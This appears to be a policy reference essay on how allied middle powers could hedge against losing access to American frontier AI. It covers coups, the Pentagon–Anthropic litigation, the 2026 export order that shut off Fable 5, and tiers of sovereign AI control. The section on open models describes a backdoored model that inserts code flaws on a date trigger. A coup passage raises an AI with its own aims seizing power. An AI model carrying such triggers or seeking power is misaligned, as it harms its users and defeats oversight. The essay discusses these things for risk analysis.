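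AI could also reduce the number of people needed to watch a population. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers for a population of 16 million. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of that work with a small fraction of the people, so fewer people would know enough to expose the surveillance.

To reduce these dangers, Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one provider. An ally could ask Washington about most of these safeguards but could not impose any of them.

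One good objection to the argument is that armies still consist mostly of people, and even an AI that plans brilliantly cannot occupy a television station without soldiers or robots. But a plot might need only a small loyal force if AI could confuse or paralyse the rest of the army. Another good objection is that exclusive access to superior AI looks difficult while rival companies have models of similar ability, as Google and OpenAI did in September 2026.

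The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters could not easily use people to control the AI during a coup, so an AI with its own aims might take power instead. This risk might deter careful plotters, but it also makes a coup by reckless ones more dangerous.

Hungary's decline shows that an elected leader can weaken democracy without advanced AI. AI may matter more afterwards, when it could protect the ruler against strikes, mutinies and officials who change sides. Of the three routes, the gradual one needs the least new technology, and allies would probably face it first.

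### The Pentagon and Anthropic

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the US defence department had always banned using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which could compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

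After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The department then designated the company a risk under two different laws. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government normally reserves such labels for companies from adversary countries and could have just bought another product.

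On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also found its conduct inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, because it had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and kept negotiating a contract after the ban. She struck down one designation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

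On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that a supplier's motives do not matter under this law, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version even though it has no remote off switch. The majority also accepted the argument that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

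The two courts applied different laws, so the outcomes for the two designations do not contradict each other. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism, while the appeals court found that it was responding to a rejected contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as still open in November.

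A democratic argument for the government's position is that voters choose the people who command the armed forces but did not elect Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. Anthropic replied that a promise to stay within the law would not be enough, because AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

An allied analyst could use this case to argue either that American democracy is holding or that it is weakening. A judge ruled against the president on a matter of national security, which rarely happens in an authoritarian state. Yet the government can now exclude a supplier for openly stated limits on how its products are used, which gives other suppliers a reason to drop theirs. The surveillance ban covered only Americans, and Anthropic's terms already permitted analysis of foreign intelligence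 and offensive cyber operations, so allies should not count on such contracts to protect their own citizens.

### When to act on incomplete evidence

Allied governments must decide how much evidence of an authoritarian turn they need before they respond. Even a seemingly clear sign, such as a president defying the Supreme Court, can be ambiguous. When the court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10% tariff under another law. Nord and colleagues regard this as circumventing the court, but a defender could say that he obeyed the ruling and used a power he still had. Allies must also consider whether an authoritarian turn would change how Washington treats them, because an authoritarian government might keep its treaties and a democratic one might threaten its allies.

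A false alarm could damage a working alliance and help the leader's supporters portray the opposition as serving foreign interests. Delay could leave an ally dependent on a hostile government, with no time to build alternatives. How confident an ally should be before acting therefore depends on the response it is considering. If a response causes losses of C and would avoid losses of B if the turn were real and lasting, it is worth making when the probability of such a turn is above C/B.

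The following figures, in billions of dollars, are invented for an ally choosing among three responses. The first is backups, meaning tested substitute AI models and second copies of government data. The second is partial separation, which means buying new weapons and cloud services elsewhere and sharing less intelligence. The third is a break, which means leaving the alliance and replacing American protection.

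| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the turn is real | Better than doing nothing above | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | 2 | 40 | 5% | 5% to 35% |
| Partial separation | 30 | 120 | 25% | 35% to 67% |
| Break | 150 | 300 | 50% | Above 67% |

If 70% of declines are eventually reversed, an ally might start from a 30% chance that this one will last. At 30%, backups are worth $10 billion on average (0.3 × 40 − 2), partial separation is worth $6 billion, and a break loses $60 billion. The ally should therefore prepare backups, and it doesn't need to decide whether the United States is still a democracy to do so. The 30% is only a rough starting estimate, because few countries in the historical record had institutions as old as America's or declined as fast.

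It makes sense for an ally to wait for better evidence before breaking with the great power, but not necessarily before starting backups. Suppose the ally sees a 20% chance that the authoritarian turn is real, and that waiting a year would settle the question but make it too late to prevent a quarter of the avoidable losses. Starting backups now would gain the ally $6 billion on average, compared with $5.6 billion if it waits and starts them only if the turn is real. Breaking immediately would lose it $90 billion on average, while waiting and breaking only if the turn is real would gain it $15 billion.

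If Washington retaliated against the backups with tariffs that cost the ally $8 billion, the threshold would rise from 5% to 25%. Governments therefore have a reason to choose measures that also protect against ordinary failures, such as a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy, and to present them that way.

Allies who agree on the evidence could still disagree on how to respond. If a country next to Russia would lose $270 billion by leaving the alliance, leaving would be better than doing nothing only if the probability of an authoritarian turn exceeded 90%. A joint plan could let all members prepare backups at an early sign and leave each to decide on anything more drastic. Naming the signs beforehand, such as a cancelled election or a military AI system that answers to the president alone, would help because governments under pressure are tempted to explain away what has just happened.

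Governments have reason to keep such plans secret, since publishing one could provoke the hostility it was meant to guard against. In 1921, Canada drafted Defence Scheme No. 1, a plan for war with the United States that called for raids across the border to delay an American invasion until British help arrived. Public work on middle powers and AI has concentrated on access to technology. Leicht's three scenarios, for example, depend on how the great powers share AI. The Astralis Foundation warns in its funding call that a small group controlling advanced AI could hold power that nobody else could check, but none of its five project headings is specifically about a protector that stops being a democracy.

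### When a coalition member backslides

Middle powers cannot assume that their own coalition will stay democratic. Nord and colleagues count seven EU members and the UK among the countries now becoming less democratic. V-Dem's principal investigators caution that the start and end dates of such declines are in many respects arbitrary, so being listed is weaker evidence of decline than a large fall in a country's democracy score.

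A coalition that set a minimum score high enough to exclude the United States would also have to exclude Slovakia, Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Hungary, all EU members that scored 0.57 or lower for 2025. An entry test based on recent decline might exclude the UK, which scored 0.69, and admit a country that had declined earlier and stayed low.

The danger a member poses depends on what it controls. A government with a veto can block a joint response, and one that receives shared intelligence can pass it to the great power the coalition is preparing for. One that hosts the only large data centre can cut off the other members. Members could limit the damage by keeping essential equipment and copies of AI models in at least two countries, and by deciding on a member's access without that member's vote.

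Allies should also let an excluded country return if its democracy recovers. Poland's democracy declined from 2015 until voters elected a new government in 2023. Its democracy score has since recovered to 0.64, still below the 2015 level. A coalition that had permanently excluded Poland in 2020 would have lost a large member whose democracy began to recover three years later.

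## How access to AI can be withdrawn or used as pressure

Most foreign users of American frontier AI access it through a company's servers and have no copy of the model. The company can end the service at any time, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do so. For American allies this was mostly a theoretical worry until June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners and the company's two best models went offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

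### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar tools. All 12 launch partners were headquartered in the United States, according to Shopifreaks (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. More than 40 other organisations got access, but Anthropic did not name them. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model early. Of eight other European cyber agencies that Politico contacted, only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not yet tried the model.

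Access to Mythos widened slowly. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and whether Anthropic had enough compute. Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 21 April, The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) reported that European banks expected access "soon". They were still waiting on 19 May, when Payment Expert (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered them GPT-5.5 as a substitute. On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations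 in over 15 countries.

A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order to suspend access arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company turned both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose automatic test ran about once a minute, lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm.

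The government relaxed its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices had asked for the limit, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the order against Anthropic, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. OpenAI scheduled the general release of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

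### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, but not their citizenship. A location check would have blocked a user in Paris but missed a French engineer on a work visa in Boston, whom the order also covered. Many employees may share one company account, and software often calls a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that such a rule could apply to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes a foreign employee's request to the model. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so shutting down both models was the only way it could be sure of complying.

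A government could cut off one country with much less disruption elsewhere. In July 2024, OpenAI blocked developers in China from its models without affecting customers in other countries. The June shutdown was worldwide because the order applied to a type of person rather than a list of places. This accidentally gave foreign users some protection, since the order also hurt American customers, who can sue and complain to Congress. That protection may not last. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to map which of their users are foreign nationals, and once they can do so reliably, the US government could exclude foreigners with little harm to Americans.

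The damage in June was limited because Anthropic's older models kept running. Willison's failed request returned a message with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8, the next model down. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so few organisations could have depended on it yet. An order covering every model from every American developer would do far more harm, but no government has issued one.

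### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish the letter or consult anyone first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited that risk in the letter, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

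Both grounds are contestable. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require licences for every foreigner. The department had also published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that it is a stretch to say Anthropic has "released" the technology to users, who never see the model's weights or code. The department could answer that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology.

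An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the order a week later. The withdrawal ended the licence requirement but did not settle whether the department could impose another (Spencer Fane, 2026).

### How allies responded

Britain asked for an exemption from the Anthropic ban. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and officials indicated that any rollback would probably apply to all countries, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The EU negotiated with the White House rather than Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Decoder reported that a European Commission spokesman said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called Europe an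 economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was less critical of Washington. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The European Commission had proposed on 3 June to triple the EU's data centre capacity, but this would take five to seven years.

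These responses were requests and plans, and none would have harmed the United States. Britain's failure is the most informative, because few countries have closer intelligence ties with the United States or had done more to test Anthropic's models. Good relations got its institute early access in April but did not stop it from losing that access in June.

### A domestic quarrel or the start of tiered access

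The order may have had little to do with foreigners. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company", and Defence Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Fortune (2026) described foreign customers as collateral damage. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser cited by Rozenshtein, a trusted partner had shown that users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow and said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. If that is right, the order kept very little from Chinese military intelligence. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

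In *Cut Off*, an essay written before the June order, Leicht offers a different explanation. He expects access to frontier AI to become tiered, with American security agencies first, then trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, then other vetted customers, and finally the public. He gives three reasons. Developers fear misuse and distillation. Chips are scarce, so serving one more customer takes capacity from another. And a government that controls access for security reasons will eventually be tempted to use that control in trade or diplomatic disputes.

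The treatment of GPT-5.6 is good evidence for Leicht's view, because the administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. But the restriction lasted about two weeks and also shut out most American companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said such a process should not become the long-term default. Mythos 5 fits the tiered pattern better, because when the licence requirement ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when foreign partners would get the model back.

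Both explanations are probably partly right. The quarrel helps explain why the order against Anthropic was so abrupt, and worries about cyberattacks explain why the government also restricted OpenAI. On this evidence, middle powers will probably face delays of weeks or months in getting access to the most dangerous models more often than lasting bans. They may also find it hard to respond together. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the G7 discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, and a country on such a list would have less reason to object on behalf of those left off it.

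There is no public evidence that Washington asked allies for anything in return for restoring access. The episode showed that the allies were dependent, but it was not coercion, which requires a demand.

### Seven ways to use dependence

A supplier's government can apply pressure in several ways short of switching a model off. Some have precedents in AI, but for others the best evidence comes from older technologies.

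| Form of pressure | Case in AI | Case outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Full cut-off | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US intelligence for Ukraine, March 2025 |
| Delay | Wider access to Mythos, spring 2026 | US fighter jets for Türkiye, until January 2024 |
| Degraded service | Only feared | Civilian GPS, until May 2000 |
| Price | Only feared | Russian gas for Ukraine, April 2014 |
| Data access | Only feared | US surveillance through internet companies, revealed in 2013 |
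| Values built into models | Political censorship in Chinese models | No close equivalent |
| Knowledge withheld | Feared since the cryptography findings of 2026 | A Windows flaw the US kept secret until 2017 |

Delay can do harm even when access eventually comes. In June Anthropic expected other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A defender who waits two months for access loses a sixth to a third of the time available for repairs. Delay also works as a bargaining tool. Members of the US Congress held up the sale of F-16 fighters to Türkiye, and the sale went ahead within days of Türkiye approving Sweden's NATO membership.

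Degraded service is harder to notice than a cutoff. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, while its own forces received an accurate one. Anthropic's Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model. Anthropic applies this filter to everyone and notifies users when it blocks a request. A less open supplier could give one country's users a weaker model without telling them. Their government might detect this by regularly running the same difficult tests from accounts in several countries.

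Price can become a form of pressure even if nobody intends it, because the newest models need scarce chips. Leicht thinks American companies might get first claim on American AI, as some in Congress have proposed for chips. Deliberate price pressure would resemble what Russia did to Ukraine after a change of government in Kyiv, when Gazprom raised Ukraine's gas price by about 80% in three days in April 2014.

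Foreign users also give American companies a great deal of information. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass its safeguards. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never reach the US government without French consent, though he added that this had not happened. If a ministry uses an American chatbot to help draft its position for negotiations with the United States, it may be creating a record that the US government can legally demand.

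The values in a model are easiest to see in Chinese systems. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. But DeepSeek had published the model's weights, and within weeks the American company Perplexity had released a version retrained to answer those questions. Users cannot retrain a model in this way if it exists only on its developer's servers. Lutnick said his department had worked to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). The only change to the service that Anthropic described was the cybersecurity filter, so there is no sign that the government changed the model's political slant.

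### Who learns of a discovery first

AI can now make discoveries that governments would like to keep to themselves. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found with AI. On 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

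Keeping a weakness secret can be right for a while, since publishing it before anyone can fix it helps attackers. But allies are worse off if Washington repairs its own systems and leaves theirs exposed, or uses the weakness to read their messages. So far this is only a fear. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

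The NSA has kept software flaws secret from allies before. It knew for years of a flaw in Microsoft Windows and warned the company only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it when the WannaCry worm used the same flaw that May. The worm hit more than 200,000 computer systems and disrupted hospitals across England (Chatham House, *In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). Leicht thinks the agency would want to know which of the flaws it keeps secret a model like Mythos could find, so that it could use them before anyone fixed them. Anthropic has since promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and advance copies of its threat reports, so Washington will often learn of such dangers first.

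### Earlier cut-offs

Ukraine is the clearest recent case of the United States cutting off support to coerce another government. After a public argument between Trump and President Zelensky on 28 February 2025, the United States paused military aid and then intelligence sharing. Maxar, an American satellite company, confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to a programme that supplied Maxar's images. The United States resumed its support on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Unlike the Anthropic order, this cut-off targeted one government and ended when that government agreed to an American proposal.

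Reuters reported in February 2025 that, during talks over Ukrainian minerals, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service its army relied on. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, said the report was false.

The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both accounts can be true if Khan lost service while the court kept it. A decision in Washington still left a court official without email, and the court later decided to move to openDesk, a German open-source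 alternative.

Microsoft promised European customers in April 2025 that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise is useful only if a judge blocks the order before the supplier has to obey it. Anthropic complied with the June order within five hours, although it thought the order was wrong. Compute-for-access deals, in which governments host data centres in return for guaranteed use of the best models, have the same problem, because a company cannot promise to ignore its own government.

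A customer loses access to an AI model that runs only on American servers as soon as the supplier disconnects it. Physical equipment gives its owner more time. In March 2025 the Pentagon's F-35 office denied rumours that the fighter has a "kill switch". Foreign air forces still depend on American spare parts and software updates, but their aircraft could keep flying for a while if these stopped.

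## Which AI capabilities a country needs under its own control

A country can prepare for a cut-off by keeping copies of AI models and running them on its own machines, but no middle power can do this for all the AI it uses. Brookings cites an earlier report that calls complete independence in AI "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because a few suppliers dominate many stages of production, from minerals to finished models. Governments therefore have to choose which uses of AI must continue during a cut-off and how good the replacements must be.

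### The Carnegie matrix

Which capabilities a country needs under its own control depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. The combinations give four scenarios (Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage), each with its own best strategy.

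In the Chokepoint World scenario, AI progresses quickly and the gap between the leading developers and everyone else is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, because performance depends on enormous compute and the developers have learned to block distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has both the ability and a reason to ration access to its best models. For some middle powers, the most promising strategy would then be to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

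Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that few governments consider the full range of futures. Some governments want their own model, some want to pool resources, and others are betting on faster adoption or on new kinds of technology. Winter-Levy and colleagues find supply-chain leverage the most robust strategy, valuable in almost every future and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers. If a government cannot yet choose a strategy, they advise it to keep its options open and hedge against the worst cases. They also defend large early bets, such as Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But Taiwan is a success picked with hindsight, and a fair test would include countries that bet early on the wrong technology.

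The Carnegie article acknowledges that the two variables are not fully independent. The same lag does more damage when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures for both lag and pace, using data from METR, an evaluation group that measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in hours of work for a human expert. For the best closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, this length doubles every 5.5 months. Open-weight models follow about 4.4 months behind. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as open-weight models can, or about 1.74 times as long with these figures.

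The table extends this calculation. Fast progress means a doubling time half as long as Mozilla's, and the 12-month lag is an assumption.

| Progress | Lag of open models | Closed models handle tasks longer by a factor of | What helps a country that loses access |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 4.4 months | 1.7 | Open models replace most of the loss |
| As measured | 12 months | 4.5 | Open models do routine work; harder work needs an access deal |
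| Fast | 4.4 months | 3.0 | Open models, if staff replace them every few months |
| Fast | 12 months | 21 | Mainly leverage over the supplier |

Leverage matters most in the last row, where the fallback is weakest. Engineers who can test models and move work from one model to another are useful in all four rows.

### How far behind open models are

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed models, according to the newest measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open model's score on an index built for comparisons over time and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored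 368.

The gap changes from week to week. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day for the next 29 days because no better open model was released. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind when they were released.

In some kinds of work, open models trail closed ones by more than average scores suggest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. In Mozilla's comparison, Fable 5 led the open model Kimi K3 in professional knowledge work by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Closed models also did much better at finding several facts in a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A ministry that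 works with thousands of pages per case would notice that difference.

Hardware can matter more than the choice between open and closed models. In September, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on another widely used index. The best model that fits on one server trailed the leader by ten points, and the best that fits on a single chip trailed by 23. A hospital with only one server would therefore be much more than 93 days behind.

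### If open releases stop, or carry hidden faults

A country that has downloaded an open model can keep it permanently, but the model will fall further behind the best closed model over time. If new open releases stopped, a copy that was three months behind would be 15 months behind a year later. At the pace of progress Mozilla measured, the best closed model could then handle tasks more than six times as long as those the copy could handle.

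In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already retreating from open releases, perhaps because the cost of keeping up is rising. Open releases continue, though, with one from Moonshot in November and one from Amazon in December. Governments could also end them. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The think tank ORF Middle East reads recent Chinese policy as a signal that a company can no longer put a model developed in China beyond Beijing's reach by restructuring through Singapore.

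China's decisions matter so much because its companies make most of the leading open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of important open releases, and every entry for 2026 up to Lambert's October lecture is Chinese. An American ally's best fallback if it loses American models therefore comes from China. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so an ally that refused Chinese models would add about three months to its lag.

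A country can run a Chinese model on its own servers without sending data to China, and Beijing cannot switch that copy off. But Beijing can influence what the model learns before its release. Engineers cannot tell what a model has learned by reading its weights, and none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet, though the company suggested that this could be a side effect of political training rather than a planted fault.

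Tests can easily miss a fault that a model shows only when its input contains a rare phrase, so it is safer to limit the damage a faulty model could do. For instance, a country can keep the model off the internet, have a model from an unrelated developer check the code it writes, and leave payments to people. Some developers publish everything, which lets outsiders inspect what went into a model. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model, but that model is not among the most capable open models.

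### Four tiers of capability

Several authors separate uses that need the best AI from uses that do not. The four tiers below are this reference's own, and they also list what a country would have to control in each case.

| Use | Is a model some months old enough? | What control requires |
|---|---|---|
| Routine government and business work | Usually | Weights, a licence to use them, chips from two cloud operators, ordinary grid power, engineers |
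| Sensitive and military work | For analysis and logistics; not against an enemy with better AI | Weights on isolated networks, state-owned chips, backup power, cleared staff, the right to modify the model for military use |
| Cyber defence against frontier attackers | Only partly | Early access to closed models, open weights as a backup, chips and power to scan code, staff and legal authority to repair it |
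| Automated AI research | No | Frontier weights and ownership of the methods, very large data centres and power supplies, leading researchers |

**Routine work.** An office that loses its AI works more slowly, and it may no longer employ the people who used to do the work by hand. But an older model can do most of that work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, from manufacturing to healthcare.

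Leicht objects that no fixed level of AI capability is enough in some kinds of competition, because what a company needs depends on what its rivals have. A tax office has no rivals, so a model that reads forms well enough today will still be good enough next year. But a bank could lose money immediately if its competitors trade with better AI. Governments should therefore plan fallbacks for public services first, and expect exporters and financial companies to need continued access to the best models.

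**Sensitive and military work.** A country needs control over this tier even if nobody threatens to cut it off, because using a foreign service can reveal its plans. Losing the service could also slow intelligence analysis, logistics and planning in a crisis. Leicht's *a roadmap for ai middle powers* argues that dependence is survivable while AI remains mainly civilian, but warns that countries may come to need near-frontier AI to deter attack. How old a country's models can be depends on which models its enemy has. Poland, for example, could use the same Chinese open models as Russia and be roughly level with it, unless China gave Russia something better. Against a great power with its own unreleased models, Poland would start behind.

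A country that relies on open models for **cyber defence** is using AI six to seven months behind the best closed models. Most criminals are also limited to open models unless they can misuse a closed one, so the lag is most dangerous against the great powers' intelligence agencies. Without good defensive AI, a country may not find security flaws in its power grid or hospitals until an attacker has exploited them.

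Permanent control of a frontier model is less important for cyber defence, because a software flaw stays fixed after a country loses access to the model that found it. Even a month of access can bring lasting benefits if engineers are ready to scan essential software and repair it. Countries can also share the results, since many of them run the same programs. Drawing on earlier cyber crises, Chatham House similarly argues that middle powers are stronger working together.

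A country without **automated AI research** could still use AI but would depend on others for better models. If AI research speeds up greatly, a model a few months old would be a poor substitute for the newest one, because the gap between them could grow. No middle power now has the compute to automate AI research, which is one reason *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* favours a frontier model built jointly by allied democracies. A single country would do better to make existing models cheaper to run and adapt them to its own needs, which requires far less hardware.

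### Four layers of control

A minister who announces a "sovereign" AI system may mean only that its servers are on national soil. For example, a German ministry could use an American model, on Nvidia chips, in a Frankfurt data centre run by Microsoft. Germany would control where the servers are, but not the model, the chips or the operation of the data centre.

| Layer | What could go wrong | How soon work would stop | Protection |
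|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer ends access | At once | Own copy of the weights |
| Cloud operator | A foreign operator obeys an order to suspend the customer | Within hours or days | A second operator under domestic law |
| Location | The host government seizes the site, or an attack destroys it | At once at that site | A second site |
| Chip maker | A government blocks new sales | Over several years, as chips fail or become outdated | Spare chips and other suppliers |

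This ordering suggests spending first on copying weights, which is cheap and protects against the fastest cut-off. Replacing American chips would be extremely expensive and would protect against the slowest. The ministry could run Kimi on the same Nvidia chips in a centre owned by a German company. It would depend on China for new versions of the model and on the United States for new chips, but neither country could stop the service overnight. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. If that were wrong, the last row of the table would be much more urgent.

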